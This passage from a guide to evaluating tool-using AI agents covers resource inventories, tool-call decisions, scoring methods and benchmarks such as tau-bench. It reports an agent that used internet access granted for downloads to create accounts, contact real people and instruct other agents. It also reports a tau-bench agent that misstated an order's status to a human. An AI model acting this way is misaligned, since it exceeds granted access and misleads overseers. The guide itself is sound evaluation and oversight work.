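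Some participants suggested combining several approaches, and an inventory has to do that. It can record function, permissions and environment from the start. Reversibility, from the risk approach, is worth a column because people can usually judge it without estimating probabilities. Monitoring is worth one too, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside the part of the system that its owner monitors. Reliability needs testing, so it cannot go into an inventory filled in from documents.

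NIST invited others to adapt both classifications. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* has the broader aim of promoting industry-led standards and open protocols for agents.

### Resources that need their own lines

A list of tools leaves out the resources that a system can reach through them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) calls the resources an agent may affect its "capability surface", and lists files, the command line, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory and physical devices. The list omits money and people, which an office agent is likely to reach long before it reaches a robot.

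Credentials come first because they give access to most of the other resources. Tools in cloud environments often inherit the permissions of their environment, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls "ambient authority". For example, a key may be stored in an environment variable, which programs running in the same environment can usually read. If the harness offers only `list_events` but the calendar key also permits writing, a code interpreter that can read the key can change events even though the agent has no tool for changing them. For each credential, the inventory should therefore record whose it is, what it permits, when it expires and which tools can read it.

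NIST's functional table has no line for money. Stein used a separate scale for payments, from 0 to 4. A server at level 0 has no payment function, one at level 1 only shows information such as past payments, and one at level 2 creates a payment request that somebody else must carry out. A level 3 server pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and a level 4 server pays directly, as with a cryptocurrency transfer. The number of public MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An agent without a payment tool may still be able to spend money, for example with a card saved in a browser or through a service that charges for each request.

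The evaluator should find out what the agent stores in memory, how long it stays there, and who else can write there. IMDA treats persistent memory as an added risk when an agent handles sensitive data, because the data can outlast the session in which the agent needed it. Agents that work together may also share a memory, so that what one agent writes becomes input to the others.

Computing power determines how much an agent can do at once and how long it can continue. The entry should describe the machine, its network access, and any limits on time or spending. It should also cross-reference any cloud credentials, since an agent with them may be able to start more machines.

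A system that works with other agents may also be able to act through their access. Some systems create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that operators cannot always see them. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change it directly, but that its outputs may pass to a system with broader permissions. The entry for another agent should therefore refer to that agent's own inventory. If the agent belongs to another organisation and no inventory is available, the entry should be "unknown".

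An agent can also ask people to do things that its own permissions do not cover, for example by phoning a locksmith. The evaluator should list each channel the agent can use to contact people (email, phone, chat, comments on shared documents), and note who it reaches and whether it uses its own name or the user's.

Laboratory equipment and robots need a different kind of entry, one that lists what the device can move, heat or release, where it is, and how somebody nearby can stop it. Such tools are already publicly available, including MCP servers for drone navigation. A system may also reach physical devices indirectly, for example through a web page that controls a building's door locks.

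### Why the declared list is incomplete

A declared list of tools comes close to describing a system's action space only if each tool does one narrow thing. A general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a command line, allows many actions that the list does not name. Desktop Commander, a public MCP server that Stein uses as an example, offers `read_file`, `write_file`, `kill_process` and `execute_command`. Because `execute_command` runs any shell command, including those that read files, write files and stop processes, removing `write_file` barely reduces what the system can do. Shell commands are also not subject to `write_file`'s limit on the number of lines it writes.

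A system can often reach the same resource by several routes. In another of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies a Google login, or through code execution if the user supplies access tokens. An inventory arranged only by tool would list Drive once, or not at all. The third step is therefore to start from the resource and look for every route to it.

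The extreme case is a computer-use agent, which IMDA explains does not need a defined tool for each action. Nobody can list all its possible actions in advance, so for a general-purpose tool it is more useful to list the limits. For a browser, these are the sites it can load and the accounts it is logged in to. For code execution, they are the files and credentials the code can read, the network addresses it can contact, and any sandbox it runs in.

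The purpose for which a tool was granted does not limit what a system can do with it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents internet access during a security test in July 2026 so that they could download software, but one agent also used it to create accounts, write to real people and leave instructions for other agents.

Narrow tools can also do more in combination than their separate entries suggest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that agents may combine tools across organisational, data and trust boundaries. For example, an agent with one tool that reads internal documents and another that sends email can send a document out of the company. A simple check is to pair every source of private information with every channel that leads outside, and note which pairs the system can use together.

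### Which tools developers install

The best public evidence on agents' tools is Stein's study, published in March 2026. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, servers that no user had starred and entries that were not really servers left 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools by function and the servers by generality. Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads on two public registries of software packages, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

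Stein names five attributes that widen the action space. It grows as agents move from perception tools to action tools (impact), from constrained to unconstrained environments (generality), and from low-stakes to high-stakes work. It also grows as use spreads to more kinds of task and more countries, and as AI agents take over the writing of tools (by February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI help). An evaluator can record impact, generality and stakes for a single system. Geographical spread matters more to a regulator watching many systems at once.

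Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up only 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved action tools. Most public tools are narrow, but the ones developers install are much more likely to give access to an unrestricted environment, so an evaluator will probably encounter such tools often.

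These figures are a better guide to access than to use. Downloads record installations and don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so if a server offers ten tools and an agent only ever calls one, all ten count equally. The figures therefore suit an inventory, but they don't support the claim that 65% of what agents do is action.

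The download figures also leave out servers that people use remotely and the ready-made connections in products such as Claude. They may reflect developers' experiments more than companies' everyday use. Stein checked them against use counts from Smithery, where tools for software and IT made up 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads. The data omit private tools, such as a bank's internal payment tool, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

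The figures on general-purpose tools are the least certain. Six experts labelled 100 servers each and agreed with the model on 72% of labels. With only two possible labels, many matches will happen by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Stein describes as fair. Agreement on the split into perception, reasoning and action was 0.7. One mislabelled popular server could noticeably change the 45.4% figure, but the gap between 14.3% and 45.4% is wide enough that some difference probably remains.

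Part of the trouble may be the concept of general-purpose access itself. Stein's examples of it are deep research, browser use and computer use, the same three that NIST puts in untrusted environments. But an untrusted environment can still be restricted, as an inbox is, and a command line in a trusted repository can be nearly unrestricted. An inventory should record trust and restriction separately.

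The labels for stakes are also rough, because they come from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Each label describes an occupation, so a tool for a high-stakes occupation may still do something minor. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

### An inventory for an office assistant

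Suppose a small firm gives an employee an AI assistant with four declared tools: calendar, email, browser and code execution. The assistant can access the employee's own calendar, read the employee's mailbox and send messages from it. The browser uses the employee's normal profile, which is logged in to webmail, a supplier's shop with a saved company card, and the system that issues visitor passes for the building. The code runs on a company machine with internet access, where a key to the customer database remains in an environment variable from an earlier project. The assistant keeps a file of notes between sessions.

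Splitting the four entries by operation gives six lines.

| Tool | Function | Permission | Environment | Can somebody undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | Perception | Read only | Internal, but outsiders can send invitations | Nothing to undo |
| Change calendar | Action (software extension) | Constrained write | Internal, with notices to outside guests | The new time, yes; the notices, no |
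| Read email | Perception | Read only | Untrusted, since anyone can write to it | Nothing to undo |
| Send email | Action (human interaction) | Constrained write | External | No |
| Browser | Perception and action (computer use) | Write, on every logged-in site | Untrusted | Depends on the site |
| Code execution | Reasoning and action (running code) | Write | Internal machine with internet access | Only where backups exist |

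Two of these lines differ from the published examples. NIST puts browser use under constrained write, which would fit a browser with no accounts, but the browser here can do whatever the employee can do on several sites. IMDA gives scheduling meetings as an example of an easily reversed action. The meeting can be moved back to its old time, but the emails to attendees can't be unsent, and moving it back sends them another.

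The resources come next, with every route the evaluator found.

| Resource | Routes | Limits in place |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Calendar and email permissions; browser sessions; database key, through code | The database key permits writing and never expires |
| Money | Saved card in the supplier's shop, through the browser | The card's own limit (level 3 on Stein's scale) |
| Memory | Notes file | None; notes remain until somebody deletes them |
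| Computing power | Company machine, through code | The machine's capacity; no time limit |
| Other agents | Supplier's chatbot, through the browser; assistants that read colleagues' mail | Unknown |
| People | Meeting guests, through the calendar; anyone, through email or web forms | The mail provider's daily sending limit |
| Laboratory equipment and robots | None found | Not applicable |
| The building | Visitor passes, through the browser | Reception checks names on arrival |

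The assistant can reach the customer database, the company card and the visitor passes, but none of them is in the declared list. The tables also show that if the firm withdrew the email tool, the assistant could still send messages through the webmail session in the browser.

The mailbox, the customer database and the notes file all contain private information. The assistant can send the contents of any of them out by email, through a web form, in the description of a calendar event with outside guests, or from a program that contacts an internet address. The three sources and four ways out make twelve pairs, all open in this deployment, which is more than the firm might expect.

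The inventory so far rests on documents and interviews, so the evaluator should test it on the running system with harmless actions. The evaluator can have the assistant send a message to a test address, try to load a page from a site that should be out of reach, and print the names (but not the values) of the environment variables its code can see. Printing those names would have revealed the forgotten database key. Logs from a week of ordinary use may also show sites or services that nobody mentioned.

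The inventory then needs a date and an owner. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are live. It also recommends a registry of third-party components. The office assistant's inventory would need a fresh check after a new MCP server, a wider permission, a new version of a tool or a new login in the employee's browser. A new login changes the assistant's access even if nobody has changed the assistant itself. A row that nobody has checked should be marked "not checked", so that a later reader does not take it for "none found".

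## Testing the decision to call a tool and the call itself

An inventory describes which tools a system can access, but we need tests to measure how well it can use them. The smallest thing to test is one tool call, which has five steps: seeing that the task needs a tool, choosing the tool, filling in its arguments (the inputs), reading the result, and stopping.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy 150 shares at the current price. The agent should look up the price, 457.23, and then place the order. The table follows this purchase through the five steps and also includes some failures that are not in the paper.

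| Step | What should happen | How failure looks in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the need | The agent looks up the price | No lookup, and an order at 557.23, a price that no tool returned |
| Choosing the tool | It calls `get_stock_info` | A call to `get_order_details`, or to a tool that does not exist |
| Filling in the arguments | It orders "Buy", 150 shares, at 457.23 | "Sell" instead of "Buy", or 1500 instead of 150 |
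| Reading the result | It reports what the order tool returned | The tool returns an error, and the agent reports a purchase |
| Stopping | It reports once and ends its turn | A second identical order, or an end before the first |

A missed call is easy to overlook because it produces no error message. The evaluator has to look for facts that no tool returned, such as the price of 557.23. Sometimes a model describes a call but never makes it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), reasoning before acting cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described calls but produced almost no valid ones.

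A model may choose the wrong tool because it was never shown the right one. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can choose among five or ten tools by reading their descriptions, but that systems with hundreds of tools often run a search first to shortlist the relevant ones. This search can miss the right tool, so the evaluator should save the shortlist with the transcript.

A model that uses a tool badly can do worse with it than without it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama3.2-3B, a calculator for word problems with large numbers. The model solved 2% of the problems when it called the calculator on 97% of them, and 14% when a budget allowed calls on only 20%. The calculator was exact, so the trouble lay in how the model wrote the inputs or used the outputs.

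Seven of the eight models that Agarwal and colleagues ran on multi-turn tasks practically never ended a turn themselves and continued to the step limit. The eighth, Kimi-K2.5, ended 97.2% of its turns. The set-up may be part of the reason seven models behaved so uniformly, so evaluators should check the harness before blaming the models.

Published error counts can also mislead. *Live API-Bench* (2025) checks each failed answer against a list of errors in a fixed order and records only the first match. An answer that names an invented tool is therefore never checked for extra arguments. If a model stops inventing tools, it may seem to get worse at arguments only because more of its answers reach that check.

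### When a call is worth making

A call is worth making when the gain in expected value exceeds its cost. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a right answer without the tool, *p*₁ the chance with it, *V* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost of the call. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, the model should call when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and each tool call subtracts 0.1. A model that is right 70% of the time unaided and 95% of the time with the tool should call it, because the expected gain of 0.25 is larger than the deduction. If the model is right 97% of the time unaided and 98% with the tool, it should answer directly, because the expected gain is only 0.01.

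With this penalty for each call, a model that is right more than 90% of the time unaided should never call the tool, however good it is, because there is less than 0.1 left to gain. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a model's need for a tool sets an upper limit on how useful the tool can be. The gain can also be small because the tool is no better than the model. Wang and colleagues give the examples of translation and summarisation, where the tool would usually be another neural network.

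A call can become worth making if a wrong answer does harm. If a mistake loses ten times what a right answer is worth, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01 of that value and avoids a loss of 0.1. The gain in the second case then rises from 0.01 to 0.11, which makes the call just worth making. The cost *c* should also include more than money and time. If a tool emails all the guests of a meeting, for example, those emails are part of *c*.

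Nobody knows these probabilities for a particular question in advance, but an evaluator can measure afterwards what a call would have changed. Wu and colleagues ran seven models on every question without the tool, with a forced call, and with the choice left to the model. In one task, the models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool, and another model scored the facts in their answers from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the seven models, with the share of questions on which each searched in brackets.

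| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

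Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither decided case by case. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the best chooser would have, but gained nothing on average. This means it mostly searched on the wrong questions, which a count of its calls would not have shown.

The last column is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it uses the better of two answers after both have been scored. Some of the difference between two runs is chance, especially for GPT-5.5, whose outputs vary from run to run, and picking the higher score always benefits from that chance. The same caution applies to the finding that forced searches made GPT-OSS-120B's answers worse on 32% of the questions it had already answered well, because those answers were already in the top band of scores and could only stay there or fall.

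### Toolformer's rule

In *Toolformer*, an early attempt to teach a model when to call a tool, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text. They ran the calls and kept each one only if its result made the following text easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

One of the texts gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, the model inserted a question to a question-answering system, which returned "6,853 km". That result made the next words much easier for the model to predict, so the call scored well.

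The measure of difficulty is a weighted loss over the tokens (words or pieces of words) from position *i* onwards:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid z,\, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token *x*ⱼ after reading the earlier text and an added prefix *z*. The weights *w* shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help almost immediately. The rule keeps a call if

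$$\min\{L_i(\text{no call}),\; L_i(\text{call without result})\} - L_i(\text{call with result}) \ge \tau$$

The minimum is there so that a call gets credit only for what its result adds, since the wording of a question can give away part of the answer.

The Nile call scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, though the 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. But the scores don't always match how useful a call is. A search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a pop single and scored 0.92, while a useful calendar lookup before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. A threshold *τ* of 0.5 would keep the search and drop the calendar lookup.

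Toolformer's rule considers only the gain from a call, measured by how much the call helps the model predict the text that follows, not by whether the model answers correctly. Schick and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the rule ignores the computation a call requires. They set the minimum gain separately for each tool to get enough training examples, not to account for that computation.

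A later experiment in the same paper shows that when calls carry no penalty, a model's total score can improve while its decisions about when to call a tool get worse. On a test of completing factual statements, Toolformer at first made a call only if starting one was its most likely next output. It called on 40.3% of the statements and tended to skip those it could complete without a tool. It got 44.3% of the skipped statements right, compared with 34.9% of all statements when it made no calls at all. Schick and colleagues then let it call whenever starting a call was among its ten most likely outputs. It called on 98.1% of the statements, and its overall score rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, but it got only 22.5% of the skipped statements right.

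### Calling too often and too rarely

Overuse is calling a tool without needing it, and underuse is failing to call one that the task needs. How often each occurs depends on how need is defined. Many tests give each question a single label for all models, but a weak model may need a calculator for a sum that a strong one can do unaided. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore defines need separately for each model. On arithmetic, the main error was overuse for Qwen3-8B, at 38.2%, and underuse for Llama-3.2-3B, at 39.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, underuse was more common than overuse for Qwen3-8B, at 17.9% against 13.2%.

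In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) found an even larger reversal with fixed labels. On held-out examples from an NVIDIA dataset, GPT-OSS 20B missed 34.2% of the steps that required a tool and made unnecessary calls on 7.7% of the steps that required none. On tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, it missed 10.8% but made unnecessary calls on 56.3%. Gemma 3 27B missed 0.2% on the Berkeley tasks but called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that required none.

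Overuse is still the more common finding. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports it as the default behaviour, as does *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which shares its main title with Wu and colleagues' paper but is a separate study. It found that six models did well when a call was right and much worse when it was not. In one example, a model calls a tool even though the user has not supplied the information the tool requires. The paper attributes overuse to a built-in bias towards calling, which remains even when the model's internal signals for and against a call are equally strong.

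A model can call a tool just because it sounds relevant. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a model that answered a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling `lawsuit_search`. Three models trained on different data made such calls on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 questions for which they should have made no call.

An unneeded call can also do harm. The models tested by Yang and colleagues accepted false results from a tool on sums they could do alone. But in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discouraged tool calls also reduced calls on the hard tasks that needed them, and telling models to call tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

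Training can make models more or less likely to call tools. SMART, a 2025 method, trains agents to skip calls when they can answer from their own knowledge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that examples of refusals in public training data are risky for small models. Depending on how the examples were filtered, they taught a model either not to call tools or not to decline.

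Because results depend so much on the model and the task, a figure from somebody else's test is a poor guide to a particular deployment. The evaluator should include tasks that need no tool and report separately how often the model calls a tool unnecessarily and how often it fails to call one when it should. If 90% of the test tasks need a tool, a model that always calls one makes the right decision 90% of the time, even though it is wrong on every task that needs no tool.

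### Comparing a call with a reference

Evaluators usually score the call itself by comparing it with a reference call written in advance. The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe as the de facto standard. For single calls, its checker turns the model's output into a syntax tree, a structured record of the tool's name and arguments, and compares this with the reference. The checker does not run the tool, so the method can cover thousands of tools with few resources. The leaderboard also tests whether models refrain from calling a tool when none fits, and includes longer tasks that run in simulated environments.

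*UniACE* (2026) writes out the matching rules as instructions for a model acting as judge. The tool name and the number of calls must match exactly. By 2026, many models did well on the simpler questions. The eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tested scored between 86% and 96% on a sample of 100 single-turn Berkeley questions. With so few questions, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

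When a task needs several tools, the evaluator can score the selection by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the tools called that were in the reference, recall is the share of the reference tools that the system called, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and email the caterer. The task requires three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. One system calls the first two but never sends the email, so it has a precision of 2/2, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. A second system calls all three but also looks up the weather and searches the web, so it has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/3 and an F1 of 0.75. F1 ranks the system that didn't email the caterer above the one that completed the task with two unnecessary lookups.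 It also doesn't measure whether the arguments in each call are right, so an email to the wrong caterer would count as correct.

*PluginEval* (2026) is stricter, counting a request as successful only if the system calls every required tool with all arguments correct, so the first system would get no credit. It measures unneeded calls with separate requests that should not trigger a certain tool, or any tool. This approach is more informative than F1 for choosing between products. A developer diagnosing errors can look at precision and recall separately, since low recall points to missed tools and low precision to unneeded ones.

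### Why matching rejects valid calls

If a matcher has only one correct call to compare against, it will reject other calls that do the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues collected examples from the Berkeley checker, which rejected a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference listed the two keywords in the opposite order. It also rejected a call that left out `page=0`, although 0 was the tool's documented default, and it rejected a date written "15 June" instead of "15th June". Some nested arguments crashed the checker, which then marked calls wrong even when they were identical to the reference.

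A more tolerant checker than Berkeley's matcher was used to rescore the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. The score rose only from 84.1% to 86.7% on Berkeley's own single-turn questions, but from 44.0% to 88.5% on Glaive, another public dataset. The Berkeley matcher is therefore fairly reliable on the questions it was built for and much less reliable on others.

A tolerant checker can accept calls that are wrong. The new checker treats a timestamp with a final "Z" as equal to one without it. That is harmless in the paper's example, a date of birth, but in Google's calendar tool the "Z" can shift a meeting by hours. Whether two calls are equivalent depends on the tool, so no general matcher can determine it from the text alone.

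The reference can also be wrong. In ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational test items, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 reference calls. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account but the reference gave the number of the checking account, so a correct call would have been marked wrong.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 results from version 4 of the Berkeley test, all from one model. The experts disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts. Causes included differences in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the request, and tests that ended before the model could correct itself. *Forethought* (2026) also reports a review of Berkeley verdicts by three experts. It took about 89 hours, the same figure Vaghasiya and colleagues give for their whole audit, so the two papers may rest on the same review. *Forethought*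 does not claim that its reviewers were independent of the system it was promoting. The 20% disagreement rate is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

*Forethought* offers a sensible rule for such reviews. A different route to the same state counts as correct, but an unrequested action with real side effects is an error, even if the final result looks similar. Evaluators can apply this rule to a sample of failures before trusting any matched score. Vaghasiya and colleagues would also check the state of the environment after the call, which matters most for longer tasks.

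### Reading the decision from inside the model

All these methods judge a call after the model has written it. Tatsat and Shater, of the bank Barclays, tried to detect the decision earlier, from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into features that people can inspect. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether the next step required a tool and whether the call's risk would be low, medium or high.

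The probe for need was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B. About half the steps required a tool, so always giving the same answer would have scored only 51.5%. The labels came from the reference, so the probe predicts what the task required, which can differ from what the model goes on to do. This makes it useful for catching omissions. It flagged about three quarters of the tool calls that the model missed, but also raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that required no tool. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their own probes predicted need better than most models' own statements did. Predicting whether the tool would help was much harder.

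The probe for risk has the higher accuracy, 90.3%, but this figure is less informative because 876 of the 987 calls in the test were low-risk. A probe that labelled every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time, with only 15 fewer correct labels than the trained probe.

The trained probe was still far more useful than that comparison suggests, because a probe that always answers "low" catches no high-risk calls. The trained probe identified 49 of the 69, but labelled 17 of the other 20 low-risk. A fairer summary is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three risk levels, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. Tatsat and Shater report it as 0.64 in one place and 0.70 in another. Their published counts give 0.70, compared with 0.31 for always answering "low".

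The risk labels are rough. Tatsat and Shater assigned them by keyword, which put `run-code` at medium and `python_exec` at high, although both run programs. On the Berkeley tasks, the probe agreed with the risk labels only 46.6% of the time. Simpler probes that used the raw activations did better on the original data, with 94.0% for risk and 81.8% for need, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because an auditor can inspect them.

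A deployer could also flag risky calls more easily by checking them against a list of risky tools. The harness receives every call to a tool it runs before executing it, so the list would reproduce these keyword labels without reading the model's activations. The case for a probe is stronger for missed calls, because the harness has no call to inspect.

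## Testing whole tasks that need tools

An agent can make several correct tool calls and still fail a task because it left one out. It can also complete the task with calls that differ from the reference calls. A whole-task test therefore lets the agent work until it stops and then checks what it achieved.

### Building a test that can run again

A test needs an environment that software can reset, a goal, and a way to check the result. To test the calendar assistant, an evaluator could fill a test account with a dozen events, one of them on Thursday, and save a copy. The goal would be to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, and a script would restore the saved copy after each run. Without this reset, the second run would start with no meeting on Thursday, so even a capable agent would fail.

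The starting state partly determines how hard a task is, since finding one email is easier in a nearly empty inbox than in a full one. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called Toolathlon, in which about two thirds of the tasks begin from a prepared state, such as an online course with dozens of students. Some services are hard to prepare. A realistic Gmail inbox would need hundreds of Google accounts to send the messages, and somebody would have to reset it before every run. Li and colleagues instead run an open-source mail program in a container, a sealed-off software environment that a script can set up and delete.

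The agent should not be able to access the correct answers during a test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a programming test, KernelBench, that left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them. They also recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically, which helps show that the task can be solved as set up.

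If the task involves a conversation, a second model usually plays the user. It receives a private description of who the user is, what they want and what they would accept instead, which the agent has to find out by asking. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with fixed data, so that only the conversation varies between runs. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the simulated user can also operate tools, as a real customer does when a support worker asks them to change a setting on their phone.

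### Checking the result

A state check compares the environment after the run with the condition the task requires. In the calendar test, a script would check that the meeting now starts at 10:00 on Friday. The agent can reach that state by any route. The check doesn't rely on the agent's own account, so an agent that claims to have moved the meeting but hasn't will fail.

The weak point of a scripted check is its list of acceptable end states. If the user would be happy with any time on Friday but the script accepts only 10:00, the script will reject good work. If it checks only the meeting, it will pass an agent that moved the meeting and deleted the week's other events. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every acceptable end state and also checking the parts of the environment that should stay the same. Some failures, such as changing an order without asking the customer first, don't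 show up in the end state.

An answer check compares the agent's reply with a reference, which suits questions such as "When is the meeting?" As with calls, exact matching can reject a correct answer, such as "10 a.m." when the reference is "10:00". A looser check that looks for the reference anywhere in the reply would accept "the meeting is not at 10:00", or a list of every hour of the day. The reference may also be wrong. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, had people review 750 results. The reviewers judged 99% of the questions valid but found the reference answer fully correct for only 79%, so grading by the answer would have wrongly failed about one task in five.

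A judging model reads the agent's answer, or the whole transcript, and grades it against written criteria. This is often the only practical way to score open-ended work such as a report. A judge that reads the transcript can also detect that the agent never asked for permission. But a judge's accuracy varies between subjects, it may grade the same answer differently when run again, and the agent's text may influence it. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with human graders in a pilot before relying on it. Li and colleagues avoid judges and write a separate checking script for each task, which takes much more work but gives the same verdict every time.

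### A customer exchanges two items

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, combine a state check with an answer check. Their test has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop's agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy to follow. The score for a task is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one, *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required piece of text, and both are otherwise 0.

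In one task, the simulated customer plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. Rossi would like a full-size keyboard with RGB lighting but will accept one with no backlight. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, is given none of this information at the start.

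1. The customer mentions wanting "a couple of exchanges" and gives a name and postcode. The agent uses them to look up the account.
2. The customer describes the keyboard. The agent reads the order and the list of keyboards, finds the ideal one out of stock and offers two others. The customer picks the one with no backlight.
3. The agent describes the exchange, the customer confirms, and the agent calls `exchange_delivered_order_items` for the keyboard alone. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
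4. The customer brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the only suitable model in stock, gets a confirmation and calls the same tool again.
5. The tool returns an error, because it accepts only orders whose status is "delivered". The agent transfers the customer to a human.

The shop allows one exchange per order, and its policy requires the agent to collect all the items before making the call. The agent had this policy in its context throughout. The order's status was "non-delivered" in the error message, but the agent insisted in its note to the human that it was still "delivered", although the agent's own first exchange had changed it.

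| In the final database | Required | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Items going back | Keyboard and thermostat | Keyboard |
| Replacements | Clicky keyboard, Google-compatible thermostat | Clicky keyboard |
| Refund to the card | $16.63 | $3.17 |
| Order status | Exchange requested | Exchange requested |

The databases differ, so the score is 0. Yao and colleagues argue that the agent has to cope with customers who don't know a shop's rules, since real customers don't know them either. That seems a fair answer here to anyone who blames the customer for raising the items one at a time and approving the first exchange, because the customer's first message mentioned more than one exchange.

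A score of zero doesn't show how bad the failure was. This agent did half the job and called for help, but an agent that refunded the wrong person would also have scored zero. The check can also be too lenient. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that exchanged both items without asking for confirmation would break the policy but still score 1.

Grading a task against a single required database makes sense only if the customer's instructions allow just one outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining those that the agent rarely or never completed. Even so, they traced four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they read to mistakes in the instructions.

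### Success once and success every time

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next, so one run per task is not enough. Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent runs a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

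$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Take an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs, with *k* = 4. Only two runs failed, so any four runs include a success, and pass@4 is 1. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, and 15 of them contain only successes:

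$$\text{pass}^\wedge 4 = \binom{6}{4} \Big/ \binom{8}{4} = \frac{15}{70} \approx 0.21$$

The same agent therefore looks perfect on one measure and poor on the other. (Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead of 0.21. That shortcut is too high on average, because lucky sets of runs raise the fourth power by more than unlucky ones lower it.)

Pass@k suits tasks where somebody can easily test several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that has reliable tests. Pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. If the agent's tools change things, pass@k overstates the agent's performance, because three failed attempts may have sent three wrong emails before the fourth succeeded.

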